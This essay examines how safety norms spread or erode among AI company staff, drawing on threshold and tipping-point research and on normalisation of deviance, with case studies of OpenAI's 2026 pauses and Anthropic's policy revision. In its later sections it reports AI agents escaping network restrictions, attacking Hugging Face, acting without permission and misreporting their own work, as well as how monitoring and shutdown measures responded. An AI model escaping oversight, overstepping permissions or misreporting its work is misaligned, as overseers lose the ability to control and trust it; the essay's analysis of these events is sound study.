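A company whose words and actions differ isn't always behaving worse than it claims. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young AI companies. Many used inflated marketing about AI because investors and customers responded to it, but tried to keep their technical work rigorous by separating it from the marketing.

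In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, employees first realised that responsible AI mattered when their employer introduced a policy on it. Even if a company publishes principles just for the sake of its image, some of its staff may believe them and expect the company to keep them.

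## How private concern becomes a shared norm among staff

Many employees may believe in their company's safety principles but say nothing when a team ignores them, because each thinks hardly anyone else minds. A concern that everyone keeps private is not a norm, however many people share it.

### Why a common concern can stay hidden

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for expressing a preference in public that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. He used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. The following spring even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately expected the Shah to survive. Many Iranians had hidden their opposition while it looked weak, so nobody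 could see how many opponents the Shah had.

In Kuran's model, a person weighs her reputation against her integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows as the side does, but she suffers if she publicly backs a side she privately dislikes. As the opposition grows, she eventually prefers joining it to staying quiet, and people who strongly dislike the existing order reach that point sooner. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) makes the same argument about Eastern Europe in 1989, and adds that people there misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed.

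Kuran assumes that people ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person hardly matters in a revolution. This is less true at work. A tester in a team of six may well stop a launch by speaking up, which gives her a reason to speak that a demonstrator in the Iranian Revolution lacked.

Employees still often keep quiet, and researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business call this "organisational silence" when it is widespread. In *Sounds of Silence*, they report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. The 85% is less alarming than it looks, because it includes anyone who had felt this way even once.

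Employees say they stay silent mainly because speaking up would hurt them or would change nothing. A man quoted in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* had experienced both. When he raised a concern about some policies, he was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't risk losing his job, so he became a "yes man". Three later studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, summarised by NYU Stern, linked silence to employees' sense that they had little power compared with others at work. Speaking up as a group can help with both problems, because a manager finds it harder to punish or ignore fifty people than one.

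### A model of who speaks up and when

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled how people wait for one another in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the share of the group that has to act before she will. Somebody with a threshold of zero acts alone, while somebody with a threshold of 80% waits until nearly everyone else has acted. The model then needs only one equation:

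x(t+1) = F(x(t))

Here x(t) is the share of people who have acted by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when a round adds nobody new.

Granovetter imagined a crowd on the edge of a riot, but the example works equally well for 100 employees deciding whether to object openly to a rushed launch. Each employee has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must object before that employee will. One has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 objects first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until everybody has objected after 100 rounds.

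If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still objects, but nobody is willing to be second, so the protest ends with one objector. The two groups of staff are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but a manager would probably conclude that the first was in revolt and the second had one malcontent.

Two offices of the same company could react very differently to the same shortcut by chance alone, even if they recruited from the same pool of people. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of them, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody acts. In another 14%, one person acts and nobody follows.

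Who has already acted also matters. Suppose a man will join once half of a crowd of 100 has, and so far 48 people have. If he has 20 friends in the crowd, of whom 15 have joined, and he counts each friend twice, he counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

An advocate can use this by finding a second objector before the meeting, preferably somebody the others know well. But management can exploit the same fragility. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones because they have more to lose. A company that publicly dismisses one critic raises many people's thresholds at once, and in the example above, changing just one threshold was enough to stop the protest.

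The simple model assumes that everyone can see how many people have acted. In a company, a complaint made privately to a manager adds nothing to the count that colleagues see. A petition with a visible list of names fits this assumption much better.

### How many people are enough

Finnemore and Sikkink offer the tentative hypothesis that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. By 1930, twenty countries had given women the vote, about a third of those that existed. In May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on land mines, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty by December. They add that some states count for more than others. France and Britain mattered because they produced land mines, and South Africa because Nelson Mandela's government had moral stature.

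Experiments have produced a slightly lower figure. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round the computer paired people at random and showed both the same face. Each person typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

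In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and they failed. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, the difference between failure and success was a single extra confederate.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, people choose the name that would have worked best in their recent interactions, so longer memories make a convention harder to overturn. Their participants behaved as if they remembered about 12 interactions. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reports a simulation in which people remembered 25 interactions and a committed minority of about 31% was needed. *Group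 interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites models in which the figure varies from 10% to 40% with the strength of people's commitment, and real cases in which a few dozen people seem to have been enough.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, did without confederates, so participants had to start the change at their own expense. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, mostly of 20, and had them choose repeatedly between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over time, more and more participants began to earn more from green, until all of them did. But anyone whose choice differed from her partner's paid a penalty, which was largest for those who abandoned blue first. The model put the tipping point at

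0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

where b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p is the maximum penalty. A larger benefit or a smaller penalty therefore makes change easier.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
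| Baseline with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with a reward for leaders | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline, all six groups kept choosing blue even when everybody would have been better off with green. With a poll, five out of six groups switched to green, although the poll didn't change anybody's pay. Participants already knew how quickly preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked by changing what they expected others to do. A company could try something similar by running an anonymous safety survey and showing all staff the results.

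Faster feedback helped much less, apparently because would-be leaders quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, which protected them from the costs of the transition but kept them choosing blue. Most people who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even when the change succeeded.

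Later research has supported the idea of tipping points more than any particular number. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) compared results from models and experiments. The average tipping point was 24% in the models and 27% in the experiments, within a range of 10% to 43%. They had only five experimental datasets, and some of the systems they examined never tipped. They also measured the point at which adoption accelerated fastest, not the number of committed people needed at the start.

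Group loyalty can prevent a shift to a new norm. *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points* describes an experiment around the 2020 American elections in which some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan political images, for the same money. Groups with neutral labels moved quickly to a new norm once the incentives favoured it. The partisan images hindered that shift, according to the researchers' commentary, *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*. If engineers come to see extra testing as a sign of belonging to a "doomer" faction, some may resist tests they would otherwise have accepted.

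An advocate cannot tell from either figure, a third or a quarter, how many colleagues she needs. Centola's participants were anonymous equals with no attachment to either name. In a company, a chief executive can impose a test without persuading anyone else, and a product manager may be very attached to a launch date. Unlike the experiment's confederates, an advocate may also tire or be dismissed.

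A more basic difference is that a naming convention sustains itself, because once most people use a name, everyone else earns more by using it too. A safety test, however, still takes a month even when everybody runs it. Colleagues' disapproval may deter people from skipping the test, but the temptation remains after the norm has spread. A company may therefore need more committed people than the experiments suggest, and may need to keep them.

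### Three staff actions

Petitions at technology companies offer a rough check on the threshold model. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure employees' thresholds beforehand and record how many names each person saw before signing.

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 employees circulated a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 3,000 had signed by early April and nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons. It dropped that commitment in 2025.

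Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than 5% signed. This doesn't refute the threshold model, which predicts how many people will join a protest, not when management will give in. Management may have cared more about who signed than how many. AI specialists were scarce, and Google could not easily have done the military work without them, just as a land mine treaty needs the support of states that make land mines. The others may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the letter, so their silence is weak evidence of whether opposition to military work was a norm at Google.

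OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday morning, about 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within about a day, more than 700 had signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

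This was a complete cascade, and it favoured management. Senior executives signed, so junior staff did not have to defy their bosses. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, which removed much of the usual risk. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted to dismiss Altman.

Once most names are on such a list, the few that are missing become conspicuous. An employee who privately sided with the board therefore had a reason to sign anyway, so Kuran's preference falsification could have inflated support for Altman, just as it can hide support for a safety norm. The number of signatures does not measure how many employees would have backed him in a secret ballot. Granovetter warns more generally that people can act together without having come to share a norm.

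In a signed statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), staff at many companies warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement's website, dated July 2026, lists 1,171.

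Signing the statement involved little defiance. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Google was more reserved, telling Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The timing may also have helped, since OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier.

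John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A thousand researchers might privately think that AI development may have to slow down, but until they say so publicly, each may assume the others disagree. A public list of names removes that doubt, much as the poll did for Andreoni's students. An engineer at Anthropic who suggests slowing down can now point out that her chief executive has signed a statement saying this may be necessary.

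However, the statement did not commit any employer to slow down, so an employee who signed it could not accuse her company of breaking its word if it carried on at full speed. As Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, the statement did not propose slowing today's models, and it argued that companies face intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked only the government to act, unlike the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which asked AI companies to protect staff who criticise them. Schulman said he would also like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

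The statement is therefore good evidence that concern about the pace of AI development had become respectable among staff, but weak evidence of a norm about what their own companies should do. A petition to delay a particular model, signed by people whose bonuses depended on its launch, would be much stronger evidence of such a norm.

### Passing a norm on to new staff

A petition can succeed in a week, but a norm has to outlast the people who first argued for it. Granovetter points out that thresholds in a group change as people enter or leave, and a growing company can take in many newcomers very quickly. (Resignations change the numbers too.)

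Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees are committed to testing before release. If it hires 50 people with no view on testing, the committed share falls from 30% to 20%, which is below the 25% threshold for success in Centola's experiment. To keep the share at 25% or more, the company would need 38 committed people, so at least eight of the newcomers would have to arrive committed or become so soon afterwards. The experimental figure may not fit a real company, but rapid hiring makes an advocate's job harder while a norm is still spreading.

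Once most people follow the norm, hiring is less likely to weaken it. A newcomer doesn't remember how the company used to work, so her first few experiences strongly shape what she considers normal. If her first launch waits while somebody fixes a failed test, and nobody complains, she will probably assume this is how engineers work. But if a manager calls the tester a troublemaker, she learns to keep quiet, whatever her induction course said about raising concerns.

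Companies also choose whom to hire, and an AI company that recruits from aviation or computer security gets people who already expect tests before release. Asking about safety at interview is less reliable, because candidates can work out which answer the company would like. If enough of them exaggerate, staff may overestimate how many colleagues would support them in a dispute. This is preference falsification again, but here it makes the norm look stronger than it is.

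Training can pass on a rule without the reasons for it. Someone who joined after the debate about testing ended may run every test without knowing which failures led the company to introduce them. This is normal for an internalised norm and causes no trouble as long as nobody questions the tests. But when a manager facing a deadline asks why one test has to take a month, an engineer who knows about the failure behind it can give a much better answer.

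## How safety commitments weaken or hold under competition

A manager facing a deadline can weaken a safety test without abolishing it by making one exception. If nothing goes wrong, the next exception is easier to justify. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because none has yet caused a disaster. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the shuttle even though engineers had repeatedly found damaged seals.

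### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but engineers who examined used boosters sometimes found that gas had eroded them. The engineers documented this openly. However, each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers took the flight as evidence that this much erosion was acceptable, and they came to see it as a normal result of flying instead of a fault.

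On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued in an emergency teleconference with NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the boosters' O-rings might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the burden of proof had reversed at NASA. The agency had once required proof that a shuttle was safe before it flew. As the launch schedule slipped, anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to prove that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers had little data, but they had a reasonable suspicion, which would have been enough to stop the launch under the old rule but not under the new one.

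The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch also could not show that the shuttle was safe. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The earlier flights were even less informative about this launch, because none had taken place in such cold weather.

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. This makes an internal advocate's job harder, because appeals to conscience will not move colleagues who already think they are being careful.

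### Four causes of drift

Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms that lead organisations to drift in this way, and argue that all four operate at AI companies. One is production pressure, which makes people treat safety work as an obstacle. In AI, this pressure comes from commercial rivals and from competition between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think it has already reversed the burden of proof, as it did at NASA. But the works they cite for this are mostly theoretical discussions of AI races. These explain why a company might demand proof of danger, but they do not show what happens in its release meetings.

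Before the Challenger disaster, NASA took false assurance from 24 safe shuttle flights. A company that releases a model without a catastrophe may likewise conclude that the model was safe and the tests were good enough. But the next model is more capable, so the earlier release may be as poor a guide to its safety as a warm-weather launch is to the safety of a cold-weather one.

Structural secrecy occurs when an organisation's division of labour keeps a warning from the people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding anything. Before the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators had got used to handling small anomalies without reporting or analysing them.

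OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more recent case. In late May 2026 an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The security team fixed what it had found and tests resumed. Within days the agents had got out again, and went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It is unclear whether the team that saw the first signs had come to regard such behaviour as normal or didn't know whom to tell.

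Barkett and colleagues illustrate the last mechanism, weakened oversight, with the Boeing 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing modified its existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. The modification also spared airlines expensive simulator training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software (MCAS) that could push the nose down. During development Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. The pilots could not override it, and the crashes killed 346 people.

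The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the agency had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. AI companies have even more freedom than Boeing had, because they largely write the safety standards and also judge whether they have met them.

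### What cases of disaster can show

Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them exceptionally well. The researchers acknowledge that because all three cases ended in disaster, they show how drift works but not how often it ends that way. An organisation that drifted for years and then corrected itself or stayed lucky would not have attracted the same investigation.

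They also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found signs of these dynamics in every sector. The review covered research that already applied the concept of normalised deviance, so this finding is less striking than it sounds.

AI developers may have an advantage over NASA and Boeing because many of their staff study and write about these dangers. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is difficult to verify.

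The concept is also harder to apply to AI. The O-rings had a design specification, so anyone could see that erosion departed from it. AI developers are still writing their specifications, and a company under pressure can change the standard instead of departing from it. A good place to look for drift is therefore in changes to companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on precautions for more capable models.

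### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, saying they had played no operational part in the work. Before release, a model with "High" capability now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

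This change was smaller than it looks, because the old ratings already took safeguards into account. But deciding whether safeguards are sufficient takes more judgement than applying the 2023 text's descriptions of medium risk in each category.

OpenAI also stopped covering persuasion in the framework. It said the framework deals with severe harm, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It did not claim to have found persuasive models harmless, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

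The most relevant addition for competition is a clause on what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements, provided that it had rigorously confirmed the facts and met three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
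- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards achieve less when a rival's system has none. If anybody can get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, refusing the same request prevents fewer attacks. That is true, but it could also be used to justify gradually weakening safeguards across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken everyone's standards over time.

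Suppose two developers keep their safeguards at 90 on an invented scale, and a newcomer releases a similar model with safeguards at 40. Under a clause like OpenAI's, both could drop to 41. If the newcomer then dropped to 20, they could follow to 21, so the least careful company would set the level for the rest. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each step might add too little risk to seem meaningful, much as each flight with slightly eroded O-rings seemed acceptable.

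The requirement to announce any change is the most useful of the three conditions, because it lets outsiders see whether OpenAI uses the clause. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when explaining its decisions in August and September 2026, and it was tightening its safeguards at the time.

### Anthropic's narrower promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up with their dangers. With narrow exceptions, this promise did not depend on what rivals did.

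In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances than before, chiefly when it leads its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

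Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. The company also said that testing for dangerous capabilities had given less clear results than it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

Critics replied that a promise to stop is most valuable when rivals are not stopping, so Anthropic had withdrawn its promise just when it might have become hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. His concern is close to Vaughan's account of the O-rings.

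The revision also makes failures harder to attribute. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have broken its word if it had trained a model without adequate safeguards, but if the industry neglects a recommended precaution, no particular company has failed. In Jurkovich's terms, part of the norm has become a moral principle, because it no longer specifies who must act.

Anthropic later delayed its Mythos model, and in September its leaders urged AI companies to slow development, a call that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Critics who infer that Anthropic stopped exercising restraint therefore have a weaker case. The company seems to have become less willing to promise to stop alone, while arguing more strongly that companies should slow down together.

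### Whether a company is learning or drifting

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish learning from the normalisation of deviance. A company that is learning would be expected to revise its policies after new information about safety, and one whose standards are eroding would be expected to revise them after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Researchers could test this by collecting every version of the companies' policies and coding whether each change made them stricter or more permissive.

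OpenAI's clause on rivals is explicitly a response to competition. Anthropic's revision had mixed reasons. The company could only have learned from experience how difficult it is to measure dangerous capabilities, but the argument about competitors would already have applied in 2023. Timing alone would not settle either case, because AI companies release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. Researchers would need many revisions to find a pattern.

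Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and noted that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation. Many commitments were also too vague to break, since most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The companies' frameworks were scored against 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management, and ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores measure only written commitments, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

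Anthropic justified its revision at length, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test suggests that a norm still existed. A company has abandoned a norm more completely if it drops a precaution and nobody inside or outside the company expects an explanation. By this standard, neither company has abandoned the norm that dangerous models require precautions. But Anthropic has largely given up the stricter norm that a developer should stop even if it must stop alone, and it did so without showing that stopping had become less necessary.

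### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026. In July it reported that it had taken an internal model offline after the model got around its restrictions, and had built new safeguards before using it again. An OpenAI employee known as roon said this came "at expense to internal acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the decision but thought people had "become numb" to models that break their instructions. He warned that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching such behaviour without fixing its cause.

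A larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Besides the attack, the company cited concern that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total figure.

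Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, and the company only partly did so. While it was still assessing the model, it allowed training and evaluation that met its new security requirements and kept many other workloads paused. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

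In 2025 OpenAI said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it was still describing plans to extend the framework to cover training and deployment together. OpenAI therefore seems to have settled much of what "Critical" required while it was deciding how to proceed with a Critical model. By then, a strict rule would have delayed a product that was nearly ready. A defender could say that OpenAI still kept its promise, because the text required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and by August it was specifying them.

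The evidence about Astra's behaviour was also mixed. In one of OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

On 20 September a different research model got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had the highest priority, they took much longer than the rules allowed.

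OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the suspension lasted 11 days, and OpenAI later built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The September incident was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to stop. Normalised deviance would predict the opposite, with the company tolerating a smaller breach because it had already survived a larger one.

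### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October and was about to hold its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify.

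GPT-6.1 sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at reporting what it had done, but better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported Jain's view that it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI could therefore have presented GPT-6.1 as a more persistent assistant, but chose not to.

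The decision is good evidence that a safety standard can stop a launch, but OpenAI may not have given up much. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, so customers still had a recent model to use. Businesses also don't want software that misreports its own work, so the problem was partly one of product quality, and objections about quality tend to meet less resistance. A harder test would be whether a company held back a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

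### Reviews before each stage

In November OpenAI said that a frontier model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

These reviews could correct NASA's mistake with the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers be required to show a model is safe before it advances, instead of letting it advance unless somebody finds a failure. They also recommend that the people who can halt a model be independent of those who want to ship it. OpenAI's reviews appear to satisfy the recommendation about evidence more than the one about independence. OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the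 decisions, and the group's advice does not bind management.

The reviews also depend on what counts as enough evidence. OpenAI wants to develop safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. In September OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Until they are that rigorous, reviewers will have to make some decisions on incomplete evidence, often while a product team is waiting.

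### What caused the decisions

Internal advocates, accidents, governments and fear of legal liability could all have led OpenAI to act. The table summarises the public record on each.

| Decision | Incident or test result | Internal advocates | Government | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | The Hugging Face attack and early tests of Astra | Role not shown | Not among OpenAI's stated reasons | Not among OpenAI's stated reasons |
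| September pause | A research model reached the internet | Role not shown | Lawmakers wanted slower development, but the president did not | Not among OpenAI's stated reasons |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in two safety evaluations | The head of safety explained the decision, but who made it is not shown | No direct request shown | No role shown |
| Reviews before each stage | Lessons from the Hugging Face attack | Role not shown | Some laws require published frameworks | No role shown |

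The evidence is strongest for incidents and test results as causes. OpenAI's explanation for the summer pause fits the timing, and the company seems very unlikely to have stopped so much work if its agents had not just attacked another business. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the pause as fulfilling a commitment to intervene when capabilities outpaced safety. Both accounts may be right, since the commitment gave the company a reason to act and the attack made that reason hard to ignore.

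Political pressure is harder to assess. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. The September pause became public hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was not simply obeying the White House. But it may have acted partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise pass stricter laws.

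The legal penalties on record look too small to explain the decisions on their own. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Delaying a major model by a month could easily cost more. Companies might even respond to such fines by writing vaguer frameworks, because a promise to "consider" something is hard to break. Lawsuits by other businesses could cost far more than these fines, but a company worried about them would have little reason to say so in public, so OpenAI's silence about liability is weak evidence that liability played no part.

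The influence of internal advocates is the hardest to trace, because OpenAI's statements attribute decisions to "we" and do not record who proposed or opposed a pause. Some advocates may have had their effect years earlier. Whoever wrote the Critical threshold into the framework in 2023 gave later colleagues something to cite when Astra approached it, even if the writers themselves had since resigned. Jain's part in the GPT-6.1 decision is more visible, and OpenAI let her explain it publicly by citing a standard the model had missed. She spoke two months after the Hugging Face attack, when any executive would have found it awkward to overrule her.

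## What happens when safety advocates leave

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. According to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and he wanted safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Although the framework remained in place, OpenAI lost someone who knew from experience how it worked before a launch.

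When a safety advocate leaves a company, the departure may give outsiders information about the company and put pressure on it to change. The company also loses the advocate's skill and influence, and the advocate may gain a new platform elsewhere.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave.

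Economists tended to trust exit, because a company that loses customers has to improve or close. Hirschman had seen this fail in Nigeria, where the state railway gave poor service even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. The railway could survive without the customers it lost because the government covered its losses. Those customers were also the ones who would have complained most, so once they switched to trucks, its managers heard fewer complaints.

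At an AI company that can easily replace its staff, the employees who care most about safety have the strongest reason to resign over it. After they leave, fewer people object to the next rushed launch.

The threat of leaving, by contrast, strengthens an advocate's voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who might resign than to one who never would. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft and got their chief executive reinstated without having to leave. Loyalty also helps, because it keeps people in the company long enough to argue. Hirschman's account suggests that an advocate has most influence when she clearly wants to stay but her managers believe she might leave.

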